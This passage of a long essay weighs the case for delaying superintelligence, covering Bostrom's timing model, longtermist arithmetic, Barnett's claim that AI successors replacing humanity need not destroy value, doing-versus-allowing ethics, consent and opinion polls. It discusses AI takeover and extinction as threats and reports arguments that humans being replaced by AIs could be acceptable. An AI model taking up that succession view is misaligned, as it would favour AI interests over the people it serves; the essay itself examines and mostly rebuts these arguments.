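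That concession matters because even a modest preference of this kind changes the results. The reader who found the mistake in Bostrom's table also asked what would happen if people were willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best wait rises from 8 months to 11 years. People would still expect to live about 1,000 more years on average, and the risk would fall to about 6%. In this example, even someone who wants only to live as long as possible loses fairly little by waiting a decade too long, so the exact dates in the tables don't deserve much weight.

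The model also treats a catastrophe as death and nothing worse. Another reader pointed out that AI might leave most people in permanent servitude to whoever controls it, which some would consider worse than dying. But Bostrom mentions that AI with the wrong goals might not kill everybody, in which case people could tolerate a higher chance of building such an AI. Either possibility could matter a great deal, but there are no reliable numbers for them.

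In the model, the risk falls while people wait, so if the best plan today is to wait three years, the best plan a year from now will be to wait two more. The reader who rebuilt the model also worried that the best plan would always be to wait another three years. This would be true if the risk stayed the same.

### The 97% figure

Bostrom wrote on LessWrong that the paper's figure of a 97% chance of extinction shows only when launching would raise life expectancy under the stated assumptions, and that reading it as an acceptable risk could be "highly misleading". The misreading is easy to make, and he is partly to blame, because the table containing the figure is headed "Acceptable AI-risk".

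The 97% figure comes from comparing launching today with never launching. In Bostrom's own timing model, someone who faced a 97% risk and expected it to fall by a tenth each year would do best to wait nearly 16 years, until the risk was about 19%. With the actual death rate, they would wait even longer.

Häggström quotes a similar number when he says that the paper sometimes favours launching immediately at a risk of 95%. That is true, but in the basic timing model it happens only if safety never improves. If the risk fell by even a thousandth of its value each year, the best choice at 95% would be to wait 17 years. He is right to find the case appalling, but it assumes that delay would not reduce the risk, which hardly anyone on either side of the dispute believes.

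The reader who rebuilt the model showed how much the calculation leaves out, even when the only choice is between now and never. A 97% chance that everyone dies gives the same average number of years as a plan that is certain to kill 97% of people and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would call that plan monstrous. Bostrom replied that killing people chosen by lot may be wrong in a way that allowing a technology to go ahead isn't, and that the plan would also leave the survivors and the dead with very unequal lives. Both are good reasons to treat the two cases differently, but the calculation that gives 97% includes neither.

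## Whether the case for delay depends on people not yet born

Barnett suspects that many people who want AI paused are mainly trying to protect people who don't exist yet. A case for delay doesn't need that motive, since in Bostrom's timing model a fairly long delay can be best even for people alive now. But it is the main motive for some, such as Habryka, who has written on LessWrong that if he didn't care about the future, he would want a different mix of policies. He would probably still favour slowing AI somewhat, but less forcefully, and would think some ways of slowing it did more harm than good.

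Longtermism is the view that our effect on the far future is a main moral priority. Much of the argument about longtermism and AI goes back to a paper by Bostrom that both sides cite.

### Ten trillion lives a second

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) starts from the fact that stars burn energy that nobody uses. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10¹³ stars. If an advanced civilisation could support ten billion people around each star, the region could hold 10²³ people at a time. Every century of delay in settling it would then mean that roughly 10²³ people never live, or more than ten trillion per second.

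That is his cautious estimate. In his bolder one, each star's energy powers computers running simulated human minds. He assumes that a star could support 10⁴² operations a second and that simulating a brain takes about 10¹⁷, so each star could run 10²⁵ minds. The loss is then about 10²⁹ lives a second.

Bostrom concludes from this that anyone who wants the greatest total well-being should simply minimise existential risk, rather than develop technology as fast as possible. Existential risk is the risk that Earth-originating intelligent life dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. A delay makes the good future start later, whereas extinction prevents it entirely. If the good future would last a billion years, starting it ten million years late loses 1% of it, and so, on average, does adding one percentage point to the risk of extinction. Galaxies last for billions of years, so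 cutting the risk by one point is worth a delay of over ten million years, however many people can live around a star.

He reaches a different conclusion on the person-affecting view, on which, in practice, only people alive now count. A large change in policy alters who has children with whom, and when, so different people are born. A delay in AI therefore makes hardly any future person better or worse off than that same person would otherwise have been.

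If no one now alive will live long enough to benefit from settling space, each person would lose about 40 years of life to extinction. Bostrom considered this a large disaster, roughly comparable to world poverty, hunger and disease. He then argued that we should assign at least a 1% chance to a breakthrough that lets some people now alive survive to enjoy the far future. Those people would have an enormous amount to gain, but only if both they and humanity survive. Someone who holds the person-affecting view therefore has to balance safety against speed. Bostrom works out that balance in detail in his 2026 paper, so the paper is less of a reversal than it looks.

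### How small present deaths become

Suppose 10²³ future lives depend on avoiding extinction, and a year's delay results in the full 62 million deaths. The delay would save as many lives as were lost if it lowered the probability of extinction by one part in 1.6 quadrillion, a change too small for anyone ever to measure. Barnett's phrase "rounding error" is accurate as arithmetic, and someone who reasoned only in this way would never base a decision on the deaths of living people.

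Shulman and Thornley make the same complaint in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, though they want governments to do far more about nuclear war, pandemics and AI. They say the longtermist argument "overshoots", because it would also justify extreme sacrifices by the present generation for minuscule reductions in risk. They think voters could rightly reject such a policy, since most people care only to a limited extent about whether future generations exist.

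An accuser could also quote Yudkowsky. The Genetic Literacy Project's *Longtermism and AI* (2023) reports that a Twitter user asked him how many people could die to stop a dangerous superintelligence. He replied that there only needed to be enough survivors "to form a viable reproductive population", since there would then still be a chance of reaching the stars. He later deleted the message. Yudkowsky expects superintelligence to kill everybody, so even someone who cared only about people alive today would prefer a few survivors to none. But he justified his answer by the chance of reaching the stars, and it is fair to hold that against him.

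None of this shows indifference to death. On the impersonal view, a person who dies of cancer this year counts as much as a person born in a million years. If two plans for AI were equally safe and one brought cures a year earlier, a longtermist should choose that plan and be glad that it saved 62 million lives, whereas a deathist wouldn't care which plan people chose. This may be little comfort to a patient whose interests are overridden whenever they conflict with those of future people, so the appeal to large future populations does support the claim that some advocates give present deaths too little weight.

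The comparison with one part in 1.6 quadrillion also leaves out the dangers that a delay poses to future people. Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies existential risk, puts the chance of existential catastrophe over a century at about 3% from engineered pandemics and 0.1% from nuclear war, which together come to about 0.03 percentage points a year. If superintelligence would end those dangers, a year's delay must lower the risk from AI by more than 0.03 points to be worthwhile for future people. For people alive now, the break-even was 0.76 points at the full count of deaths. The threshold is therefore about 25 times lower on the impersonal view, which is a big difference but far smaller than a factor of a quadrillion.

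In the earlier example, with a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait for people alive now was about 9 to 15 years, depending on the death rate. If everyone who might ever live counts equally, the best wait is about 49 years, and most people alive today would be dead by then. The wait is that long because it is best to continue until the risk from AI is down to about 0.3%, when another year of safety work removes only as much risk as the other dangers add.

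In this example, the case for the first decade or so of delay doesn't depend on the unborn, but the case for the next three decades depends on them almost entirely. The 49 years come from combining Ord's estimates with Bostrom's example, and neither of them proposes such a wait. The calculation also assumes that safety research would keep succeeding at the same rate for half a century. If progress slowed after the first few years, as Bostrom expects, the best wait would probably be much shorter on both views.

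### What if AI inherits the future?

Barnett's 2025 essay, *The standard case for delaying AI*, criticizes the longtermist argument on different grounds. He says the usual case has two steps. The first is that even a tiny cut in existential risk is worth more than faster progress, as *Astronomical Waste* argues. The second is that AI poses such a risk and delay would reduce it.

Barnett says the two steps don't fit together. A huge asteroid could destroy both humanity and any chance of a later civilisation. AI that killed everyone would still exist afterwards, and could build a civilisation that spread through the galaxy. If those AIs had good lives, a strict utilitarian, who cares only about total well-being, should count their lives too. The catastrophe would then kill eight billion people without destroying the value of the future.

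He compares this to the way generations replace each other. Even without AI, everyone alive today would eventually die, and different people would take over the world. If that isn't the end of all value, he asks, why would it be so much worse for AIs to take over? He concludes that many advocates of delay rely on a preference for the human species as such. He calls this preference speciesist, meaning that it favours a group merely because of its species, and says it isn't utilitarian.

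Bostrom's paper gives him some support. Its definition of existential risk refers to Earth-originating intelligent life, which could include AI, and the larger of its two estimates includes minds that run on computers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also treats the end of the human species and the destruction of humanity's future potential as "different claims". It classes human extinction as existential only on the assumption that our prospects would end with us. Anyone who thinks successors could carry on those prospects would have to explain what counts as continuity.

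This doesn't make Barnett a supporter of human extinction. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports that the idea of AI succeeding humanity has been gaining support. Some of its supporters oppose any human suffering, while others have tried to found a religion that worships an AI. Barnett writes that he doesn't want AI to replace him or anyone else by force.

But a strict utilitarian who accepted Barnett's argument and kept Bostrom's numbers would have to go much further than Barnett does. If AI successors would live lives just as good as ours, killing every human would end about eight billion lives, while delaying space settlement by five years would prevent about 5 × 10²¹. The utilitarian should therefore launch superintelligence immediately, even if it were certain to kill everyone. Numbers this large can make living people count for almost nothing in an argument for speed as well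 as in an argument for caution.

Barnett avoids this conclusion partly because he isn't a strict utilitarian. He describes his morality as a mixture of attachment to people alive now and a broader concern for well-being. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (Barnett, 2026) also gives a reason to distrust the numbers on either side. Nobody would accept a disastrous war because a calculation showed that its benefits would outweigh its harms over the next billion years, and he thinks AI policy should be no different. Anyone who appeals to the far future would need to show that a delay changes it permanently. If AI will eventually run the world anyway, a delay may only postpone that.

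One forum reader, Denkenberger, replied that even a slim chance of a permanent change is enough. Suppose there is only one chance in a billion that preventing an AI takeover keeps humanity in control for good. With 10²³ lives at stake, prevention is still worth 10¹⁴ lives on average, or about 12,000 times the number of people alive today. The calculation is right if humans would use the future much better than AIs would. But it also lets a chance too small for anyone to estimate outweigh everybody alive, which is what Shulman and Thornley object to.

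Without forecasts of the far future, the question is what a delay does for people alive now. Barnett accepts this, and says a one-year delay would clearly be worthwhile if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but he rejects a ten-year delay that cuts it by one point. Most AI-risk advocates who count only the living could agree with both judgments, and would then argue with him about which case is closer to the truth.

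### What AI lives would be worth

Barnett allows that a utilitarian could consistently support delay. AIs might not be conscious, in which case a galaxy full of them would contain no well-being. They might also suffer terribly, or have worse goals than ours. He complains that advocates rarely argue for these claims in any detail. Many effective altruists in fact think AI could be conscious, because they believe that a mind depends on what a system computes rather than what it is made of.

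The replies to his 2026 essay supply some of the missing arguments. Dylan Richardson thinks that AI might be conscious but very unlike us, with experiences that begin and end with each task, or bursts of agony that stop only when a human gives positive feedback. Such minds might never build a civilisation. Toby Tremlett points out that AI could help someone release a deadly engineered disease before machines can look after themselves. If the disease killed everyone, the power stations would fail and there would be no successors. AI would then resemble the asteroid, though Tremlett thinks such a disease is unlikely to cause extinction.

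Others argue that humans are at least a safer bet than AIs. A commenter on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that people who think hard about their values may reach conclusions similar to one's own, and that the richest people already devote a large share of their wealth to what they call altruism. This is some evidence about humans, but not about what AIs would do with the same wealth. Barnett answers that companies will train AIs on human writing, so the AIs' values won't be random either.

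He thinks the uncertainty is symmetrical, because AI lives could be worth much less than ours or much more, and that we should therefore suspend judgment instead of treating delay as the default. That would be reasonable if we had to choose now and could never learn more, but the point of a delay is to give us a chance to learn more.

Suppose an AI civilisation is equally likely to be worth nothing or twice as much as a human one. Its average value is then the same as the human one's, so a strict utilitarian has no reason to prefer either. But if a few years of research could reveal the answer, people could keep the human future in the first case and choose the AI one in the second, which would raise the average by half. On the impersonal view, that gain far outweighs the delay. People who remained in charge could also create AIs with good lives, without anybody having to die first. The argument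 fails if research can't settle the question, and nobody has yet shown how it would.

### Whether anyone is replaceable

Many people would reject all these calculations. In the comments on Barnett's essay, one critic said that it sounds evil to accept the death of humanity because its replacements would be happier or more numerous, and took this as a reason to give up pure utilitarianism. Another readily said that he values human civilisation over an AI civilisation that killed everybody.

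Barnett asks how this differs from caring about a nation more than about the people in it. He also suggests replacing "human values" with "North American values" in the usual arguments, to see how arbitrary they sound. Habryka answers that we share a great deal with the next generation through genes and culture, and that people have obligations to those who came before them and those who come next. Ord similarly says that concern about extinction can rest on the past as well as the future, because a generation that lets humanity die out betrays everyone who handed the world down to it.

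Barnett is right that these aren't utilitarian reasons, but that doesn't make them bad ones. Parents who would be horrified to see strangers replace their children, however happy the strangers were, aren't making a mistake about total well-being. A person who thinks nobody is replaceable should also care a great deal about an 85-year-old who dies the year before a cure arrives, and so has equally strong reasons to oppose an AI takeover and to keep any delay as short as possible.

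People can also expect AI successors and still oppose a rush. *Eigenism* (2026) argues that people shouldn't rely on confining much more capable successors for ever, and should try to be the kind of ancestors those successors will want to protect. It still condemns reckless AI development as a gamble with civilisation.

### Do people care what comes after them?

Human extinction harms living people who want humanity to continue, even on a person-affecting view, at least if that view gives weight to what people want and not just to how long and how pleasantly they live. Barnett doubts that most people strongly want humanity to continue. He imagines a choice between two futures. In one, everybody alive gets a hundred more years in utopia and then dies painlessly, and conscious aliens take over the world. In the other, everybody has two hellish years and dies in pain, and new humans replace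 them. He expects most people to choose the first.

They probably would, but the example doesn't isolate what it is meant to test, since the living are treated wonderfully in one future and horribly in the other. Habryka has a better example, in which everyone becomes infertile but otherwise lives happily until they die. He is confident that almost any politician would call this extremely catastrophic, although it wouldn't shorten anyone's life.

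A commenter on Bostrom's paper argued that people don't act as if they care much about future generations, since birth rates are falling around the world and governments have let emissions rise for decades. Habryka cited rules for storing nuclear waste over hundreds of years as evidence that people do care. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on the current population than on such things, and often leave their successors large debts. These examples show that people put the present first, but not that they would be content for nobody to come after them. Someone who wants only one child, or none, may still be very upset at the thought of a world without children.

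*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports three surveys, two in the United States and one in China. Between 66% and 70% of participants thought extinction within a century would be bad, and fewer than 10% thought it would be good. The reasons participants endorsed most strongly for thinking it bad were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died.

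But when Americans ranked eight issues by importance, preventing extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The typical American participant put the chance of extinction this century at 5% and said it would have to be 30% before preventing it became society's highest priority. In one experiment, first asking people about a threat to a single city lowered that threshold but made no difference to how they ranked extinction against other problems.

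*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) reported a similar finding from 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. Participants thought humanity should prevent extinction, but didn't see it as uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that killed nearly everyone and allowed a recovery. The reasoning in *Astronomical Waste* implies that the difference between those outcomes matters more than anything else.

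Most people, then, seem to care about humanity's future without being longtermists. That concern could affect the case for delay, because even a modest willingness to give up years of life for future generations makes the best wait in Bostrom's model much longer. But none of these surveys asked about such a trade, and participants who ranked healthcare first might be reluctant to wait for cures.

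### Reasons for delay that don't need the far future

A person can also argue for delay without appealing to future generations. In *"Long-Termism" vs. "Existential Risk"*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that talk of distant generations is an inefficient way to make people worry about something that could soon kill them and everyone they know. Greg Colbourn, replying to *From an altruistic cause prioritization perspective, existential risk seems to require longtermism*, says that trying to avoid being killed by uncontrollable AI isn't longtermist, or even altruistic.

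*Prioritizing x risks may require caring about future people*, the post Colbourn was answering, claims only that someone deciding how to help others most might need to count future people before putting existential risk ahead of animal welfare or global health. Even that may not be true. A comment on the post considers spending $234 billion to reduce the risk by one percentage point, which works out at a little under $3,000 for each present life saved. That would be a very good price for a charity. In any case, a person can think malaria nets are a better use of money than AI safety research and still not want companies to take a 20% risk with everybody's life.

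Shulman and Thornley make the most careful case that the interests of people alive today are enough to justify reducing existential risk. From published estimates, including Ord's 10% for AI over a century, they calculate that the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in a nuclear war, engineered pandemic or AI disaster in the next decade, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which governments already use for road safety, would justify much more spending on prevention, and that this spending would reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist policy. This is good evidence that concern about AI doesn't require longtermism, but weaker evidence for a delay, because better protective equipment and laboratory safety don't hold back cures, whereas delaying AI could.

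Habryka thinks a rule based only on people alive today would be dangerous. If people slowed AI only when each year of delay cut the risk of extinction by more than one percentage point, he says, they would be accepting a 1% chance of extinction every year in return for speed, and humanity would more likely than not die out within a century. A 1% annual risk does compound to 63% over a hundred years. But as another commenter replied, people wouldn't face the same choice every year, because once superintelligence had arrived safely and cured ageing, they would have no reason to keep taking the risk.

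Several people oppose fast AI development while rejecting longtermist arithmetic. An older argument of Bostrom's gives future people enormous weight, and Häggström wrote that he felt "extremely uneasy" about politicians ever taking it literally as a guide to policy. He says the same with even greater force of the 2026 paper, which gives future people no weight. One LessWrong reader defends person-affecting views as sincere and altruistic but rejects Bostrom's conclusions, because they care most about preventing suffering and fear that AI could cause a great deal of it.

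AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) criticizes longtermism and effective altruism, and insists that nobody should treat superintelligence as inevitable. That isn't a call for a pause, but people who doubt that superintelligence is coming have little reason to put up with harm from today's AI for the sake of cures that superintelligence might bring.

### When the two views disagree

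The table applies both views to a five-year delay that halves the risk of catastrophe. It uses the full count of 310 million deaths during the delay and Ord's estimates of other dangers. The last row shows the result if AI successors would be worth as much as people.

| | Low risk (2%) | High risk (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Person-affecting view | Against delay: saves 82 million, loses 310 million | For delay: saves 820 million, loses 310 million |
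| Impersonal view | For delay: removes 1 point of AI risk, adds about 0.15 points of other risks | For delay: removes 10 points of AI risk, adds about 0.15 points of other risks |
| Impersonal view, with equally valuable AI successors | Against delay | Against delay |

Hardly anyone fully accepts the view in the last row, and Barnett doesn't. The views in the other two rows disagree only when the risk is low, and even that disagreement depends on using the full count of 310 million deaths from delay. On the middle assumptions used earlier, the delay would lead to about 39 million deaths, and both views would favour it.

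Barnett's accusation is therefore strongest against someone who thinks the risk is about 2%, expects AI to save tens of millions of lives a year, and still wants a long delay. That person is asking the living to give up a great deal for people who may never exist. But if someone puts the risk at 20% and expects a five-year delay to halve it, the delay they are asking for is in the interest of people already alive.

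### Taking every advocate for a longtermist

People who make the charge often wrongly assume that all AI-risk advocates are longtermists. The mistake is understandable, since *Astronomical Waste* strongly influenced the people who first worried about AI, and many of them still accept its argument. But it leads critics to think that refuting longtermism also refutes the case for delay. The person who argued with Barnett on the Effective Altruism Forum called total utilitarianism "silly" and still expected a pause to reduce the risk by more than a percentage point a year.

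Longtermists also differ among themselves. William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped popularize the idea, wrote in a comment on Alexander's post that he prefers to promote longtermism over "strong longtermism". Longtermism treats the far future as one important priority among others, while strong longtermism puts it first. He thinks the two recommend the same actions most of the time. A thirty-year ban on AI could easily be an exception, because someone who also gives substantial weight to people alive today might support the first ten years and oppose the rest.

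The simplest way to find out whether an advocate's case for delay depends on people not yet born is to ask what they would want if only people alive today counted. Habryka has said he would probably still want some slowing. An advocate who would drop the proposal in that case should say so, because the people who would die during the delay have an interest in knowing whom it is meant to benefit.

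## Responsibility, consent and the unequal stakes of old and young

Delaying AI could save more people than die waiting for it, and still wrong those who die. A surgeon may not kill a healthy visitor for his organs, even to save five patients, so a favourable count of deaths isn't always enough to make an act right. Andreessen calls delay "murder", which puts it among the acts that such a count can't excuse. Whether it belongs there depends on the distinction between doing harm and merely allowing it, which philosophers have argued about for decades.

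### Killing and letting die

Most people think it is harder to justify killing somebody than failing to save them. James Rachels disagreed, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* recounts the two cases he used. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones means to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels thought Jones behaved as badly as Smith, and concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

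Rachels argues in *Killing and Starving to Death* that letting people die of malnutrition is just as bad as killing them, and that each of us could save some of them by giving money. An accelerationist could use the same principle to argue that delaying AI is as bad as killing. But the principle also applies to anyone who spends money on a holiday instead of famine relief, which probably includes most accelerationists. Since nearly everyone in a rich country is guilty under this principle, it is a poor basis for singling out AI-risk advocates.

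Warren Quinn thought the bath cases missed the point. Two acts can be equally bad when neither has any justification, even though one would need a much stronger reason to justify it. The police need less of a reason to enter your house than your neighbours do, but a police break-in with no reason at all is at least as bad as a neighbour's. Similarly, Jones would have had a good excuse if he had been busy pulling five other children out of a pool, whereas Smith couldn't have justified drowning his cousin to save five others.

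If Quinn is right, supporters of a delay need less justification than they would for killing, but "we only let them die" isn't a full defence. Someone who held back a cure for no good reason could be as much to blame as a killer.

### Stopping someone else's rescue

A government that bans the training of larger AI models stops other people from doing something that might save lives. That is more than standing by, though the ban doesn't give anybody cancer. Philosophers have a set of examples for this harder case. In one by Jeff McMahan, a man jumps from a burning building, and a firefighter puts a net under him and runs off to help elsewhere. The man's enemy pulls the net away, and the man falls to his death. This looks very much like killing, even though the enemy never touched him.

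In another of McMahan's examples, you have given your accountant control of your money, and because of a misunderstanding he is about to donate a tenth of your income to save people in a poor, remote village. You call him and tell him not to. Villagers who would have lived then die, but most people would say you let them die rather than killed them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes four approaches to such cases. Some philosophers class them all as doing harm, some class them all as allowing it, some put them in a category of their own, and some, including McMahan, divide them between the two. On McMahan's rule, taking away protection counts as merely allowing harm only if you provided the protection yourself and it either needs more from you to keep going or hasn't started working yet. The table applies his rule to AI.

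| Who acts | Whose rescue | Result on McMahan's rule |
|---|---|---|
| A company halts its own AI research | Its own, not yet working | Allows the deaths |
| A government bans everybody's AI research | Other people's, not yet working | Does harm |
| A government blocks a finished cure | Other people's, already working | Does harm |

This gives some support to Barnett, who compared a government that enforces a pause to a man holding a gun to a surgeon's head. Matthew Hanser reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He thinks preventing a rescue is usually no worse than letting someone die, but is worse if the resources the victim needed didn't belong to the person who prevented it. Governments mostly don't own the AI companies' computers, so on his view a pause that prevented a rescue would usually be worse than letting people die.

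Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland argue that people should sacrifice more to avoid removing someone's protection than to avoid letting someone die, but less than to avoid killing. In experiments they ran with Matthew Lindauer, participants also treated removing protection as separate from both killing and letting die. So a law that delays AI probably isn't killing in the full sense, but its supporters can't describe it as just leaving people alone.

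The burning building differs from the AI case in two ways, though. The net already exists when the enemy takes it, whereas the cures people expect from superintelligence don't exist yet and may never. More importantly, the net endangers no one, while superintelligence might.

Suppose instead that a fire engine is racing towards the building down a street full of market stalls. A policewoman stops it for two minutes while people get out of the way, and someone in the building dies. She has prevented a rescue, and if the street was empty she is seriously to blame. If it was crowded, hardly anyone would accuse her of killing. Whether an AI law is more like the enemy's act or the policewoman's depends on how dangerous AI is and how much safer the law would make it.

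Launching superintelligence could also be a way of doing harm. Frances Kamm asks us to imagine driving five people to hospital for an antivenom they will need within hours, when one healthy person is blocking the road. It seems wrong to drive over that person, even though all five will die otherwise. If a company launched a superintelligence that killed everyone, we would naturally say that the company had killed people while trying to save others. That description isn't certain, because a machine would have done the killing. Fiona Woollard argues that how the distinction between doing and allowing harm applies to people who design and use machines depends partly on conventions that nobody has established yet.

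At the full count of deaths, a year's delay breaks even if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 0.76 percentage points. If killing someone is twice as bad as preventing their rescue, the delay needs to lower the probability by only 0.38 points, because each death in a catastrophe counts double. If we accept Andreessen's principle and count deaths from delay as killings too, the figure returns to 0.76. Even on his own terms, a year's delay that lowers the probability by a full point leads to fewer expected killings than launching at once.

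### Blaming the disease

The LessWrong reader who argued with Barnett about factories and surgeons gave another reason to reject the word "harm": most people asked who or what killed a sick person will name the disease, not whoever has recently slowed research. The reader added that if someone forced a scientist to retire early, patients would be wrong to take revenge for the cures they never got. The reader also said that patients have no right to the results of a scientist's work unless the public has already paid for it.

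The reader wanted to work out who has to justify themselves. We demand more justification for a policy that harms people than for one that fails to help them, so saying that regulation "causes grave harm" makes it harder to defend. Barnett replied that if somebody stops a cure for his cancer and he dies, he is still dead, whatever they call it, and that it made no difference to him whether he could have sued. The reader then conceded that the dead person is harmed, but still held the disease responsible.

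That doesn't settle much, because naming the disease as the cause of death doesn't excuse everybody else. The fall killed the man at the burning building, but his enemy is still guilty. The reader made a better point about Barnett's emphasis on force. A surgeon who walks out halfway through an operation harms the patient without forcing anyone to do anything. Similarly, an AI company that slows down voluntarily could still do wrong, for instance by switching off a medical service that patients already depend on.

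A consequentialist, who judges acts only by their results, has a simpler answer. Barnett has said he mostly thinks this way and doesn't find the distinction between acts and omissions very compelling. McMahan (1993), in *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid*, has a similar doubt about the choice between killing one person to save two and letting the two die. He finds it hard to believe that how someone acts on one occasion could matter more than everything good in a whole human life.

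But anyone who holds this view has to count the lives a delay saves as fully as the deaths that result from it, and calling the delay "murder" adds nothing to that comparison. Barnett expects a pause to save very few people, so he can consistently call it a disaster. To say that it would be wrong even if it prevented more deaths than it caused, he would have to bring back the kind of distinction he has rejected.

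People's judgments here may also depend on wording. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between two plans for fighting a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When they described one plan as saving 200 people for certain, 72% preferred it to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When they told another group that 400 people would die under the same plan, only 22% chose it.

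People can also describe a delay to AI in both ways. "Delaying AI will kill 62 million people a year" takes a world with cures as the baseline and counts the delay as a loss, while "AI could save 62 million people a year" takes the present world as the baseline. Kamm answers that the difference between doing and allowing can't depend only on gains and losses, since all six people in her antivenom example stand to lose their lives. But Fiery Cushman and colleagues found that people's moral judgments affect whether they see an act as doing or allowing. Someone who already thinks a pause is wrong may therefore see it as killing, while a supporter sees it as a decision to wait.

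### An operation that the patient hasn't agreed to

A surgeon who cuts someone open isn't guilty of assault, mainly because the patient agreed. Bostrom compares superintelligence with heart surgery for a patient who needs a bypass. Without it, he might live for several more months, with a small but gradually growing daily risk of a fatal heart attack. The operation could kill him at once, but if it works he will have many more years in better health. Whether and when to operate depends on how he feels about risk, how much he cares about later years, how much better his life would be, and whether a more skilful surgeon is likely to become available.

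This comparison works well for someone deciding about their own life. It shows why a large risk can be worth taking when the alternative is also death, and why it might still be sensible to wait for the better surgeon. But only the patient can settle most of the items on that list. Kulveit objected, in a comment on Bostrom's LessWrong post, that the analysis leaves out the patient's own preferences and gives the decision to a "utilitarian social planner".

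Häggström complains that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent, an omission he considers shockingly elitist. He asks for informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population, and accepts that requiring everyone's consent would be too much because it would amount to a permanent ban. Yudkowsky and Soares add that, as far as they know, nobody has asked sick and dying people whether they want to put their families in severe danger for a possible cure, or asked the families.

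On the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader asked Barnett who gave AI companies the right to risk eight billion lives. He answered that everyone ultimately bases their moral decisions on what they personally find acceptable. That may be true, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a surgeon also bases his decisions on what he finds acceptable and still needs the patient's consent.

Doctors sometimes operate without consent when a patient is unconscious and would otherwise die within the hour, because they assume he would want to live. An accelerationist might say that humanity is in a similar emergency, with 170,000 people dying every day. But most people are conscious, and there is time to ask at least some of those concerned.

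A harder reply is that nobody has asked the sick whether they consent to a delay. If a 70-year-old with Alzheimer's disease would gladly accept a 20% risk of death for a chance of recovery, a law that delays AI overrides her wishes. The usual answer is that we need people's consent before we do something dangerous to them, but not before we leave them as they are. This answer relies on the distinction between doing and allowing, so it won't persuade a consequentialist. It is also a weaker defense of a legal ban than it seems, because a ban does more than leave people alone.

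The patient with Alzheimer's can accept a risk to her own life, but she can't accept it on behalf of her neighbours. If only volunteers faced the danger from superintelligence, a law that stopped them would be very hard to defend, but everyone else would face the same danger.

### What the pollsters asked

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 American adults by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's polling institute. In late September 2026, 64% said that AI in the United States was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. Another 27% said the pace was "about right" and 8% said it was "too slow" (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

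People who have never thought about the question may pick one of the three answers anyway. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February poll that asked a similar question but also let people say they weren't sure. In that poll, 16% weren't sure, but 63% still said "too quickly" and only 2% said "too slowly". The two polls were seven months apart, so the comparison is rough, but the majority doesn't seem to come from people with no opinion.

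The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (30 September 2026) reports that 38% of Americans were very concerned, and another 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. People often quote the combined figure of 73%, but "somewhat concerned" could describe someone who loses sleep over AI or someone who first thought about it during the poll. When asked which worried them more, 52% said people who use AI to do harm, and 33% said AI agents acting on their own.

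People can also worry about extinction without treating it as urgent. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues.

We learn more about consent from polls when the question mentions a trade-off. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% were opposed. Given four options for what American companies should do, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly found that Americans want development slowed but not stopped, although they are optimistic about scientific advances.

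However, the drawback described in these questions is slower AI, not the deaths of people who might have been saved. A respondent who pictures a chatbot upgrade arriving later hasn't agreed to give up a cure for cancer. To test whether people would accept the tradeoff that the two sides are arguing about, a pollster would have to describe it, perhaps like this: "Suppose that launching an advanced AI now has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and otherwise leads to cures for most diseases. Waiting five years would lower the chance to 6%, but up to 300 million people who might have been saved would die in the meantime. Would you launch now or wait?" The answers would probably depend heavily on the numbers, which many people would reasonably doubt.

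Even a perfect poll couldn't supply the kind of consent a surgeon needs. If 64 of 100 patients agree to an operation, the surgeon still can't operate on the other 36. The polls also cover only the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population. A majority can give a government some authority to act, but on present evidence American voters would give more of it to a government that slowed AI than to one that sped it up. Häggström's solid majority for a launch looks a long way off, at least in the country that leads in AI. Distrust also makes consent less likely, and 74% of Americans told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

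### Who gains most from speed

Treating everyone as one group hides a conflict between people's interests. Bostrom points out that old and sick people are more likely to die before a late launch, and poor and miserable people have more to gain from a successful one. If they think only of themselves, both groups should want superintelligence sooner than healthy, comfortable people do.

The formula from Bostrom's timing model also works for one person, if that person's own death rate at launch replaces the world average. The table uses the earlier example of a 50% risk that falls by a tenth each year, with rough death rates by age for a rich country. The results are not Bostrom's own.

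| Person | Chance of dying this year | Best wait |
|---|---|---|
| Patient with an even chance of surviving the year | 50% | Launch at once |
| Aged 80 | About 5% | Two to three years |
| Aged 50 | About 0.4% | About 14 years |
| Aged 20 | About 0.07% | About 28 years |

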